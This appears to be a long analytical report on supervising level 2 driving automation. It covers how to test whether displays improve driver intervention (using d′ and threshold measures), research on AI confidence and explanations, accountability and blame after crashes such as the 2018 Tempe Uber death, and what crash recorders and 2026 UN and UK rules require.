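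Counting how often people accept or reject an AI's advice is ambiguous unless we also know whether the advice was right. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) measured automation bias by how often people agreed with an AI's parole recommendations, right or wrong. Agreement was 58.9 per cent without explanations of the AI's fairness and 56.6 per cent with them, a difference that could easily be chance. Even a large drop would have been hard to interpret, since people might have been rejecting good advice.

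Reaction time matters too, but averaging it over only the drivers who reacted can mislead. If a display makes some of the slowest drivers stop intervening altogether, the average reaction time falls because they are no longer counted. It is safer to report the share of all drivers who acted while it could still help. Drivers may also touch the wheel well before they are fully back in control. Saghafian, Alsos and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Automation and Human Oversight*, cite a figure of about 27 seconds for people to recover from another task before taking over.

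The remaining measure is what the driver knows. In the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), which Endsley devised, experimenters compare a person's picture of the situation with the true state of the simulated world. In the heartbeat study, experimenters similarly froze the simulation and asked about traffic. Some of the questions for a supervisor should be about the machine, such as which vehicles ahead the car has not detected and what it will do at the junction. A driver who answers well may still crash, like the Volvo drivers who watched the obstacle and hit it, but the answers help to locate a failure. If drivers with the display know no more than those without it, the display isn't informing them. If they know more but intervene no better, the failure comes after they have taken in the information.

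### A display that only makes people reluctant

Suppose a carmaker tests a display on 100 faulty and 100 sound episodes. Without the display, drivers intervene in 60 of the faulty episodes and 20 of the sound ones. With it, they intervene in 43 and 10. They therefore miss 57 faults instead of 40, so the test does not show that the display improves supervision, even though needless interventions halve and the share of interventions that are justified rises from 75 to 81 per cent. The drivers probably also find the car more pleasant to use.

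Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out a signal from noise, assumes that each episode leaves the driver with some impression of trouble. Faulty episodes give a stronger impression on average, but the impressions from faulty and fault-free episodes overlap. The driver intervenes when the impression passes a personal threshold. Drivers can therefore change in two separate ways, by getting better at telling the two kinds of episode apart or by moving the threshold.

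The measure of telling them apart is called d′ ("d-prime"), and the measure of the threshold is c:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

H is the share of faulty episodes in which people intervene, and F is the share of sound episodes in which they do. The function z converts a share into standard deviations on a normal curve, so z(0.5) is 0. A d′ of 0 means people are guessing, and a positive c means they tend not to intervene.

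Without the display, z(0.60) is 0.25 and z(0.20) is −0.84, so d′ is about 1.1. With it, z(0.43) is −0.18 and z(0.10) is −1.28, and d′ is again about 1.1.

| | Without the display | With the display |
|---|---|---|
| Interventions in 100 faulty episodes | 60 | 43 |
| Interventions in 100 sound episodes | 20 | 10 |
| Correct responses out of 200 | 140 (70%) | 133 (66.5%) |
| Discrimination (d′) | 1.1 | 1.1 |
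| Threshold (c) | 0.29 | 0.73 |

The display has only made people more reluctant to intervene; it has not helped anyone to recognise a fault. People made 17 fewer needed interventions and 10 fewer needless ones. If the display had cut needless interventions to 10 while people still caught 60 faults, d′ would have risen to about 1.5 and correct responses to 75 per cent.

Two hundred episodes per condition is a fairly small test. If the episodes were independent, chance could easily explain the fall in correct responses, and the true change in d′ could be about half a unit in either direction. The shift in the threshold is much harder to explain by chance.

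The percentage of correct responses also depends on the share of episodes that need an intervention. In the earlier constructed case, where 20 of 10,000 minutes need one, the same intervention rates would give 80 per cent correct responses without the display and 90 per cent with it, even though people miss more of the faults with the display. Somebody who never intervened would score 99.8 per cent. Testers should therefore report the two intervention rates separately.

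Reluctance to intervene is sometimes justified. In those 10,000 minutes, the display would prevent about 294 needless interventions for each extra fault missed. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm a needless intervention and a missed fault each cause. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) applies the same theory to people taking advice from an AI. When the AI is more accurate than the person, even someone who is poor at spotting its errors can do better by accepting its advice freely. But a carmaker that wants drivers to interfere less should say so rather than present the result as better supervision.

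### Confidence and explanation in decision aids

Experiments with computer decision aids suggest that this pattern is common. Zhang and colleagues asked 72 people to predict from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. After making a prediction, each participant could keep it or switch to the AI's. Some saw the AI's confidence, stated as "correct 8 times out of 10", and these figures were well calibrated.

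As the designers hoped, people who saw the confidence figure switched to the AI's prediction more often when its confidence was above 80 per cent, while the others switched at much the same rate throughout. But their final predictions were no more accurate, probably because people found the same cases hard as the AI did, so their own judgement was no better when the AI was unsure. Drivers can have the same problem, since thick fog obscures the road for both the camera and the driver.

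In a second experiment, bars showed how much each fact about the person had raised or lowered the AI's prediction. This explanation neither helped people decide when to trust the AI nor improved accuracy, but only nine people saw it, far too few to rule out a benefit.

Bansal and colleagues ran a much larger test, with 1,626 participants. They had noticed that earlier studies that found a benefit from explanations used an AI far more accurate than the people it was helping. In one, people spotting fake hotel reviews were 51 per cent accurate alone and 75 per cent accurate with the AI, which would have been 87 per cent accurate on its own. In such a task, anything that persuades people to accept the AI's answers will raise their score, even an explanation that doesn't help them notice the AI's errors.

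So they chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally good. When judging whether beer reviews were positive, people alone scored 82 per cent and the AI alone scored 84 per cent. Together they scored 89 per cent when the AI showed its confidence, and 88 per cent when it also gave an explanation. For the beer reviews and the logic questions, explaining the AI's preferred answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. In a car, accepting the machine's decision means not intervening, so this is close to the constructed display.

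Book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong about them, people who saw the explanation did better than those who saw only its confidence, perhaps because most of its mistakes were obvious. The team also tried an adaptive version, which gave reasons for the second most likely answer as well whenever the AI's confidence was low. It made people less inclined to agree with the AI in those cases but did not significantly improve their accuracy. They still had to find the right answer themselves and catch the errors the AI made with high confidence.

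### What newer studies add

Both experiments used technology that is now outdated, because the AI could only choose among a few fixed answers. Language models write whole paragraphs and can express their confidence in words.

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024; journal version 2025), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues studied how people interpret a model's expressions of confidence. Participants read a model's answer to a question and estimated the chance that it was right. The researchers varied the length of the explanation and whether the model wrote that it was sure, somewhat sure or not sure. People's estimates followed the wording closely. They also rose with length, although longer explanations did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones. People's AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with only the answer and the expression of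 confidence, both close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. The models' internal confidence scored about 0.75 to 0.78, so it contained useful information that was not reaching readers.

Steyvers and colleagues then looked only at cases where the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence. In those cases people judged the model's accuracy better, but their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve. When they overruled the model, they were right 33 per cent of the time, while the model was right on 39 per cent of those questions. A driver who doubts the car has an advantage over someone answering a physics question, because the driver can often slow down without knowing exactly what is wrong.

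More detailed information about uncertainty did not solve the problem either. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people hard medical questions and a language model's answers, half of which were wrong. One group saw no uncertainty information. The others saw an uncertainty score for the whole answer, a score for each reasoning step, or shading on individual words.

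Shading the words made people agree with the model more. When reasoning steps were scored, people checked fewer facts elsewhere, apparently treating the scores as a substitute for checking. None of the displays reliably improved accuracy, though the questions may have been too hard. A supervisor who watches the confidence display instead of the road would be making the same mistake as the people who checked less.

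However, *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of people and computers answering questions together, found that explanations citing specific evidence in the question increased appropriate switching by 12 per cent. This fits the driving results, in which a missing lane line or an undetected pedestrian gave drivers something to check.

The most encouraging result is that people got better with practice at judging when an AI was right. In Li and Steyvers's *Learning to Trust* (2026), 200 people each made 50 such judgements, seeing only the AI's stated confidence. The AI was right half the time, and people learned after each judgement whether they had been correct. When the AI's confidence was a fair guide, they accepted 72 per cent of its right answers and 48 per cent of its wrong ones in the first ten trials. In the last ten, they accepted 90 and 18 per cent. By the formula above, d′ rose from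 about 0.6 to 2.2, so people had improved at discriminating right answers from wrong ones rather than just shifting their threshold.

People learned roughly equally well whether the AI consistently overstated or understated its confidence. They had more trouble when high confidence meant that the AI was probably wrong, and 44 per cent of that group never learned to adjust. So drivers may be able to adjust to a display that consistently exaggerates. But the experiment took about nine minutes and gave feedback every time, whereas a driver who brakes early seldom finds out whether the car would have braked.

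### The case against transparency research

All these studies used volunteers with no professional stake in the task. Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020) considered nuclear control rooms, where trained crews supervise automation for a living. In *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency*, a report for Idaho National Laboratory, they concluded that the evidence for showing people more information was not good enough to guide design.

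Their criticism focused on the Situation Awareness-Based Agent Transparency model, which uses levels like Endsley's to set out what a machine should disclose. They found that researchers had put the levels into practice in different ways, sometimes within a single display, so it was unclear what the experiments had tested. More transparency improved performance in some experiments but not in others, and effects on workload were mostly weak. Three of the publications didn't report on situation awareness, even though the model is based on it. One other found small effects on it, and another found none. They also wanted such tests to include a baseline condition without transparency, because comparing a little transparency with a lot can't show whether either is better than none.

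Skraaning and colleagues add that disclosure can do harm. They cite a 2009 control-room experiment at HAMMLAB, a Norwegian simulator laboratory, as demonstrating that showing operators how automation works may overload them and distract them from their main tasks. Some automation is better hidden from the user. Electronic stability control, for example, corrects a skid without giving the driver an explanation, and it saves thousands of lives a year.

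These critics question the evidence without rejecting the principle of transparency. Skraaning and Jamieson describe the HAMMLAB experiment in a 2019 paper whose title refers to the "human performance benefits" of transparency. The Idaho report also argues that seeing what the hidden system was doing would have helped the 737 Max pilots tremendously. The evidence is patchy, but that doesn't show that transparency fails. Most of it came from military command and control, which is very different from operating a nuclear plant or a car.

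Supporters of transparency, such as Sanneman and Shah (2022) in *The Situation Awareness Framework for Explainable AI (SAFE-AI)*, cite some of the same experiments as evidence that it improves people's performance. They may claim less for transparency than critics assume, since they hold that a good explanation supports situation awareness without guaranteeing it, and that awareness is necessary but not sufficient for good performance. Saghafian and colleagues, who reviewed 12 articles on human oversight, similarly treat transparency as one of several requirements, including the overseer's authority and ability to step in.

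That position is reasonable but hard to refute, because whenever a transparent display fails to help, a supporter can say that something else was missing. To address this, Sanneman and Shah propose measuring awareness, workload and trust alongside performance, so that a failure can be traced to one of them. The critics are right that realistic tests are needed. Each system has to be tested with and without the display to show whether the display is worth including.

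### A test plan

A test in a car should randomly assign drivers to two groups that get the same car, instructions and training, with the display switched on for only one group. If the display is elaborate, a third group should get a plain warning light, to test whether the extra detail helps. Bansal and colleagues' explanations looked useful at first but did no better than a simple confidence score.

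The drivers should be ordinary customers, including older people and people who haven't read the manual. The carmaker's own staff know too much about where the system fails.

They should then use the car for several weeks before the main test, because the novelty of a display wears off, habits form, and drivers may learn to read the signal or stop noticing it. Everyday driving won't produce enough faults to judge the display by. At the constructed rate of 20 faults in 10,000 minutes, someone who uses the assistance for 20 hours in a month will meet two or three, and perhaps nobody will record them accurately.

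Testers therefore have to stage the faults afterwards, in a simulator or on a test track. They should include both faults that the car's monitor detects and faults that it misses, and analyse the two separately, because a display that helps drivers with detected faults may make them less alert to missed ones. The monitor should also give false alarms as often as it does in real use. The episodes without faults need to look worrying, for example with the car braking late but adequately, because drivers have little reason to intervene on an empty road.

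The first fault is the most informative, because drivers expect another after it. A test that uses only first faults would need about 150 drivers in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 60 to 75 per cent in the share who intervene. That is several times as many drivers as in most of the driving studies described earlier. The carmaker can use later episodes to count needless interventions and ask awareness questions, but the questions should wait until after the first fault so that they don't put drivers on their guard.

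The carmaker should write down in advance what each result would mean.

| With the display, compared with the group without it | What has probably changed |
|---|---|
| More needed interventions, no more needless ones | Drivers recognise faults better |
| Fewer of both, with d′ unchanged | Drivers are more willing to leave the car alone |
| More of both, with d′ unchanged | Drivers are quicker to interfere |
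| Better answers about what the car has missed, but the same interventions | Drivers know more and don't act on it |
| Higher trust and nothing else | Drivers like the car more |

Only the first row shows better supervision. The third might still be worth having at level 2, where a needless touch of the brake usually does little harm and a missed fault can kill someone.

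## Accounting for events to people who are not experts

A carmaker that stages faults on a test track knows in advance what the car will do wrong. On a public road, people usually find out after the car has hit something or nearly done so. They often ask the driver first why it happened, but the driver may know very little about what the car was doing.

### What accountability requires

Mark Bovens, a public administration scholar, wanted to establish whether European Union bodies were accountable to anyone. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a person, court or parliament. The actor must explain and justify their conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

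This narrow definition excludes much of what organisations call accountability. Publishing data does not qualify by itself, because no particular forum has to examine it. A press release does not qualify either, because its readers cannot question the company. The consequences can be informal, such as a ruined reputation, and the forum need not impose any. But if none are possible, Bovens thinks the actor is only supplying information.

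Bovens, in *Two Concepts of Accountability*, distinguishes this mechanism from accountability as a virtue, which is a willingness to answer for what one does. The Tesla drivers who said that any crash would be their own fault showed some of this virtue, but their accepting blame does not make the carmaker answer questions.

After a crash, the driver easily fits the definition of an accountable party, since the police can question them and a court can punish them. The manufacturer fits less easily if it holds the data and decides what to release. The car does not fit at all, because nobody can oblige it to justify itself or make it face consequences. It can produce an explanation of why it braked, which a person can use as evidence when giving an account.

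### Who asks, and what they need

| Who asks | What they want to know | What they need |
|---|---|---|
| Victim or family | Why it happened and who will answer for it | A person who can explain it in ordinary language and take questions |
| Driver | What the car was doing, and whether they could have prevented the crash | A timeline of the car's mode, its messages and their own actions |
| Investigator | What failed, and whether it will fail again | Complete data with accurate times, and the means to replay the event |
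| Court | What each party had a duty to do, knew and could have done | The same facts, and an expert whom lawyers can cross-examine |
| Public | Whether these cars are safe to share the road with | Published findings that cover many events |

In *2.8 Explainability*, guidance for the car industry on the University of York's website, Omeiza and Kunze treat an explanation as an account that one party gives at another's request. They say a car should be able to explain what it has seen, what it plans to do and what it has done, in terms the person asking can understand. They list passengers, "auxiliary drivers", pedestrians, developers, regulators, insurers and accident investigators among the people who might ask. The list omits victims' families and courts, although they may have the most at stake.

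*Providing and Assessing Intelligible Explanations in Autonomous Driving* (Omeiza, 2022), a doctoral thesis, shows why some of these people need much more than others. It describes the "Molly problem", a test case from the International Telecommunication Union in which an unoccupied self-driving car hits a girl called Molly, who is crossing the road alone, and nobody sees it happen. Investigators would have to rely on what the car detected and on the road rules and signs it acted on, so they need a comprehensive and faithful explanation. A passenger needs one that is easy to follow, and few existing methods provide it. Heatmaps, for example, colour the parts of an image that most influenced the software, but a lay person learns little from them.

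The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, similarly advises in *What goes into an explanation?* that different audiences may need different levels of detail and different language. But all accounts of a crash should come from the same record. The version for Molly's parents can leave out most of what the investigator sees, as long as it does not lead them to a different conclusion about what happened.

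A court also has to ask whether an explanation is faithful, because a rationalisation would be seriously flawed as evidence. In *Justifiability and AI*, Babic, Cohen and Savulescu mention the criticism that software explaining an opaque model after the event merely rationalises what the model did.

### Answering for a machine one does not understand

A driver can owe people an answer but be unable to give one. Coeckelbergh (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability*, approaches this problem through Aristotle's view that people are responsible for an action only if they have enough control over it and know what they are doing. Aristotle's examples of ignorance include not knowing the instrument one is using, which Coeckelbergh thinks philosophers often overlook. He argues that someone who uses a self-driving car all the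 time without knowing how it makes decisions does not, in a sense, know what they are doing.

His main argument is about the people affected by a decision. He assumes that only humans can be responsible, so when a machine makes a decision, the responsibility stays with those who develop and use the machine. Being responsible includes being answerable to the people one's actions affect, who can reasonably ask why a decision was made. Developers and users can't answer if they have no way to find out the reasons, so they need systems that are transparent enough, even if they would be content not to know. He does not demand complete transparency, because a good human explanation includes only what the listener wants and needs to know.

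The argument is sound for developers, but its standard is too high for drivers. Most drivers could not explain how anti-lock brakes work, but they can still answer for going too fast on ice. Drivers can fairly be asked what they knew of the car's limits, what it showed them and what they did. The manufacturer should explain why the car acted as it did. Coeckelbergh recognises that many people share responsibility for such a system but admits that this does not settle how to divide it.

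Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022) also argue, in *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, that a human who decides on the basis of a system's recommendation is responsible for the decision only if they have an explanation of the recommendation available. This suits a doctor reading a suggested diagnosis, but a level 2 driver receives no recommendation and may have only two seconds to act. The explanation would have to be something the driver already knew or could take in at a glance.

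A driver supervising a system they never understood can still truthfully say, "I thought it would brake." That explains why the driver did not intervene, but not why the car did not brake or why the driver expected it to. The expectation may have come from the manual, the advertising, the display or months of faultless driving. If the police or the court stop at the driver's first answer, they will not hear from the people who could explain the car's behaviour and the driver's expectation.

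Omeiza and Kunze expect the car to give the account, whereas Coeckelbergh wants people to give it, with the car's output to help them. Coeckelbergh is right about accountability in Bovens's sense, since a car cannot be answerable to anyone. The York guidance is more useful on what the account should contain. It describes a method that builds explanations from the car's observations, its actions and the rules of the road. The rules matter because an account has to justify what the car did as well as explain it. "The car stopped because the light was red" does both, while "The car stopped because its stopping score passed 0.7" explains the stop but doesn't justify it.

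### Whether explanations shift the blame

Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2022) argue in *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* that explanations could misdirect blame rather than help people find out who is responsible. People judge blame partly by the reasons behind an action, so a system that gives reasons may look like an agent that acted on them, and draw blame away from its designers.

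They also worry about the people a decision affects. Telling someone that more collateral would have got them a loan suggests that they could have changed the outcome, even if they had no way to get more collateral. Designers choose what an explanation contains, so they could exploit that impression.

Lima and colleagues' argument is mainly about the algorithm and the people subject to its decisions. Their only claim about users is that users may absorb responsibility from designers because they are closer to the harm, and the researchers leave the matter to future work. A level 2 driver is both a user of the system and subject to its decisions, and can be killed by its mistakes.

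Three of the four researchers then tested whether explanations shift blame, in three studies with 1,153 people in total (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2023, *Blaming Humans and Machines*). In the first, 209 people read about an AI system that rejected a woman for a programming job. Some saw no reason for the rejection, some read that she lacked experience, and some read that the system had rejected her for being a woman. They then rated from 0 to 6 how much blame the system, its developer and the company using it deserved.

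The ordinary explanation did not significantly change how much blame any party received. The sexist one increased the blame on the developer and the company, but not on the system. In the second study, 406 people read about a hospital system that left a woman with symptoms of a heart attack waiting for eight hours. They blamed all three parties more when she died than when she was treated, and the increase was largest for the hospital. Again, an ordinary explanation did not shift blame between people and the machine.

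The effect predicted in 2022 did not appear. The 2023 paper even mentions an earlier study in which users were blamed less when a machine explained its mistake. However, the first study was only large enough to detect a moderate effect, about half a standard deviation, so it could have missed a small shift. The explanations also came after the decision, too late to prevent anything. In a car, the worry is that a message given before a crash will later allow someone to say that the driver had been told.

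In *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2018) had participants read about cars that killed a pedestrian. In the most relevant cases, one driver was in control and made a mistake, and another was monitoring and failed to step in. Each driver could be a human or a machine. A car with a machine driver and a human monitor is roughly level 2, although the paper lists such cars as level 3.

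| What the machine driver shared the job with | Average blame on the machine, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Another machine as monitor (study 1) | 68.0 |
| A human as monitor (study 1) | 57.2 |
| Nobody, in a fully automated car (study 2) | 75.6 |
| A human as monitor (study 2) | 59.5 |

People blamed the machine 11 to 16 points less when a human was supposed to be watching, although it made the same mistake in every case. In the first study, they also blamed human drivers about 17 points more than machine drivers when both had erred. A machine that made the only mistake got about as much blame as a human who did, so people were not lenient towards machines in general. They did not think the machines were less competent either. The effect disappeared in a third study, where the car had to hit either one pedestrian or five.

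This is good experimental evidence for the moral crumple zone, at least among people reading short stories. The figures combine ratings of blame with ratings of causal responsibility, and ratings of the car with ratings of the company that made it. The stories also did not vary what the driver had been told, so the results don't show whether informing drivers increases the blame they receive. An experiment could test this by describing the same crash to three groups, with no warning in the first version, a symbol one second before impact in the second, and a spoken warning ten seconds before impact in the third. Only the ten-second warning should make readers blame the driver more. If the symbol did too, carmakers would have a reason to add warnings that benefit only themselves.

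### What to record

People misremember crashes, and Coeckelbergh points out that those involved may want to misrepresent their role. A fair account therefore needs a record made at the time of the crash.

| What to record | The question it answers |
|---|---|
| Mode: which features were on, and what caused each change | Who or what was supposed to be driving? |
| Perception: objects detected, their labels and predicted paths, and camera images | What had the car missed or misread? |
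| Confidence: the estimates and the thresholds in force | Did the system have any sign of trouble? |
| Messages: every symbol, sound and vibration, with start and end times | What had the car told the driver? |
| Driver state: direction of gaze, hands on the wheel | Was the driver in a position to notice? |
| Inputs: steering, pedals and buttons, and the car's own commands | Who did what, and when? |

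All entries in the record need timestamps from a single clock, since an error of half a second could reverse the order of a warning and the driver's braking. The record also needs the software version, or nobody can replay the event. Carmakers often record the system's confidence and its messages to the driver for use by their own engineers, but these entries matter most in judging a supervisor. Without them, the record may show that the driver did nothing but not whether the driver had any reason to act.

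Regulators distinguish two kinds of recorder. An event data recorder stores a few seconds of speed, braking and similar data around a crash. *Proposal for a Supplement 1 to the 02 series of amendments* (2026), on the vehicle-rules website GlobalAutoRegs, describes a proposed UN text under which these recorders would not store the location, the date and time, or any information about the user. Such a recorder cannot show by itself who was in the driver's seat. A data storage system for automated driving records when the automation was on and when it prompted the driver to take over. UN regulators endorsed guidance on these systems in June 2025, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Data Storage Systems for Automated Driving (DSSAD)* (2025).

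How far back the record goes also affects who looks responsible. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) reports that an April 2026 correction to the draft UN rules on automated driving made camera images mandatory from seven seconds before a triggering event to seven seconds after it. At 110 km/h, a car travels about 214 metres in seven seconds, so the images will often show what the car failed to detect. But seven seconds is too short to show how the driver had been supervising, because it would miss a message that came 30 seconds earlier or attention that had gradually faded over 20 minutes.

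Video takes a lot of storage, but the mode, the messages and the driver's gaze can be recorded as numbers. Twenty such signals, stored ten times a second at four bytes each, take about half a megabyte for ten minutes, which a carmaker could easily keep.

If the car saves data only when it detects a collision, it keeps no evidence of its mistake when a driver brakes just in time. Hard braking or a sudden takeover should also trigger a save, so that the car records near misses.

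Recording a driver's face and eyes intrudes on their privacy, and the recording may become evidence against them. Keeping it in the car, overwriting it regularly and limiting who can view it would reduce the harm. The driver and any victim should also have access to it, because otherwise the carmaker controls the evidence about its own conduct.

### An account of a near miss

Here is an invented record from a level 2 car travelling at 90 km/h on a main road in the evening. Time zero is when the driver brakes.

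| Time | Record |
|---|---|
| −12.0 s | Low sun on the camera. Confidence falls from normal to reduced. Amber symbol on the instrument panel, no sound |
| −7.5 s | Driver's gaze moves from the road to the centre screen |
| −6.0 s | Stationary object detected 195 m ahead, labelled "roadside". No braking planned, no message |
| −2.0 s | Gaze returns to the road, 95 m from the object |
| 0 s | Driver brakes hard, 45 m from the object. Assistance switches off |
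| +3.1 s | Car stationary, 6 m from a parked van that is partly in the lane |

A company that wanted to protect itself could write, "The driver did not respond to a visibility warning and had to brake sharply." Every part of that is true, but it leaves out that the warning was silent and that the car had detected the van but had no plan to slow down.

A fairer account for the driver, or for someone sitting in the van, would be:

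> The car was steering and controlling its speed, and the driver was responsible for watching the road. Low sun was dazzling the car's camera. Twelve seconds before the driver braked, a small amber symbol came on without a sound. He does not seem to have looked at it. Six seconds before he braked, the car detected a parked van but wrongly treated it as beside the road. The car did not slow down or warn the driver, who was looking at the centre screen. He looked up four seconds later, braked two seconds after that, and stopped six metres from the van. We do not know whether the car would have braked later by itself.

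This account has about 120 words and no technical terms. It describes what each party did, in order and with the times, and what cannot be determined from the record. It uses "does not seem to" because a camera can only estimate where someone is looking.

A reader can also use the account to question each party. The driver has to explain why he looked at a screen for five and a half seconds. The manufacturer has to explain the wrong label, and why a car with a dazzled camera did not make a sound when it detected something ahead. If the car had made a sound then, and the driver had braked two seconds later in response, he would have stopped more than 100 metres short of the van.

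Before using accounts like this, a carmaker should show some to ordinary readers and ask who could have prevented the event, and when. If readers of the company's short version blame only the driver and readers of the full version do not, the short version is misleading, even if each of its statements is accurate.

### The crash in Tempe

The Uber crash that the Delft group analysed happened in Tempe, Arizona, on the night of 18 March 2018. The test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she was pushing a bicycle across the road. Its software was driving, but because the software was still under test, the operator had the duties of a level 2 driver. The car kept an unusually good record of events. The NTSB's final report, from November 2019, refined the timings in its preliminary report.

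| Time before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 s | The software detected Herzberg and labelled her a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 1.5 s | It changed the label repeatedly, between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other" |
| 1.2 s | It determined that a collision was imminent, and began a one-second delay meant to prevent needless braking |
| 0.2 s | It began to slow the car and sounded an alert |
| 0.02 s | The operator took the steering wheel |

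Each time the label changed, the software stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path, so it failed to recognize that she was crossing the road. Its designers had also not accounted for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. Just before the final report came out, Coeckelbergh wrote that the software seemed to have identified her as a "false positive", a common explanation at the time. The record gives a more specific explanation, which is also more useful for preventing similar deaths.

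The operator told investigators that she had been monitoring the system's interface, but the NTSB concluded from video inside the car and her phone records that she had been distracted by a television programme streaming on her phone. Without a record of the driver's state, investigators would have had little evidence beyond her own account.

The NTSB gave the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the crash. It also criticised Uber for assessing the risks badly, overseeing its operators poorly and doing too little about automation complacency. Some months before the crash, Uber had cut the crew of each test car from two people to one.

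In 2019, a county prosecutor announced that there was no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. But prosecutors charged the operator with negligent homicide in 2020, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation.

Uber had to answer the NTSB's questions, Arizona suspended Uber's testing, and the company settled with members of Herzberg's family. But only the operator was prosecuted. This is the pattern that Awad and colleagues found, although one case cannot show that the same bias produced it. It is also easier to prove that one person was watching a phone than that a company's many decisions amounted to a crime.

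The alert sounded only a fifth of a second before impact, so the record does not support the idea that the car warned the operator in time.

### The rules in late 2026

Several sets of rules now specify what information driving automation must give its user and what it must record. None of the rules described below requires a car to show a continuously updated estimate of its confidence.

| Rule | What the user must be told | What must be recorded or reported | Status in October 2026 |
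|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 157, automated lane keeping (level 3) | Whether the system is on, and when to take over | Switching on and off, takeover requests and their causes, emergency manoeuvres, detected collisions | In force since 2021 |
| UN Regulation 171, driver control assistance (level 2) | The system's status, and warnings when the driver disengages | The manufacturer monitors the system in use and reports safety problems | In force since 2024 |
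| UN Regulation 185, automated driving systems | Depends on the user's role | Data on automated driving, with images in the corrected draft | Adopted in June 2026, not yet in force |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | When to take over, with time to do so | Detailed duties left to regulations | Law, but largely not yet in operation |
| EU AI Act | No direct duty for approved cars | No direct duty for approved cars | Law, with duties still being phased in |
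| IEEE 7001 | How the system works and why it acted, at the higher levels | Varies by level | Published in 2022, voluntary |

Regulation 157 has the most specific rules on takeovers. After asking the driver to take over, the car must keep driving and normally wait at least ten seconds before it starts a manoeuvre to stop. As first adopted, Regulation 171 required a warning to level 2 drivers who had looked away from the road for about five seconds, and it barred manufacturers from describing a system in ways that mislead customers about what it can do. These details may have changed, because the Council of the European Union listed both regulations among those that UN regulators might amend in June 2026.

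That session also produced the new regulation, which UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) describes as part of the first global set of rules for fully autonomous driving. Regulators adopted it on 24 June, and manufacturers will have to support their systems with a safety case, a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). The regulation covers cars, buses, lorries and some light vehicles (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026).

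The regulators were still changing the requirements for data recording shortly before the vote. A document explaining how to interpret the rules was also still a draft, expected to reach a working group in September (GlobalAutoRegs, *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation*, 2026). New UN regulations take effect no sooner than six months after the UN notifies member countries, so this one cannot apply before the end of 2026. A parallel text, Global Technical Regulation 26, is for countries such as the United States that do not use the UN approval system, and each must put it into national law.

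The UK Act comes closest to settling who is responsible for the driving. When an authorised self-driving feature is on, the person in the driver's seat becomes a "user-in-charge". The courts cannot convict that person of offences arising from how the car drives, and a company must take responsibility for the car's behaviour instead. The protection ends if the car asks the user to take over and the time allowed runs out, so a case could depend on a record of when the request began. The Act does not extend this protection to level 2 drivers. The government says it aims to have the whole system working in the second half of 2027.

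The EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to keep logs, give their users clear information and allow human oversight. These duties do not apply directly to cars that go through EU vehicle approval, but the European Commission must take them into account when it writes future vehicle rules. EU data protection law may matter more to a driver for now. Omeiza notes that its Article 12 requires organisations to give people information in an intelligible form. The duty concerns personal data, such as a recording of the driver's gaze, so it does not oblige anyone to explain why the car failed to brake.

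IEEE 7001, a standard from an international engineering association, goes furthest on explanation. It defines transparency levels from 0 to 5 for different groups, including users, the public, accident investigators and lawyers. A carmaker can use it to specify that a system must answer "why" questions, but no law requires the carmaker to do so.

Recording requirements are weakest at level 2, where drivers bear the most responsibility. A level 3 car must record its takeover requests, but a level 2 driver may be held responsible for missing an error that the car never announced. GlobalAutoRegs lists a 2026 proposal to make event data recorders cover driver assistance and safety system interventions, which would help show what the car did. To judge the driver fairly, a court would also need to know what the car had detected and what it had shown the driver.
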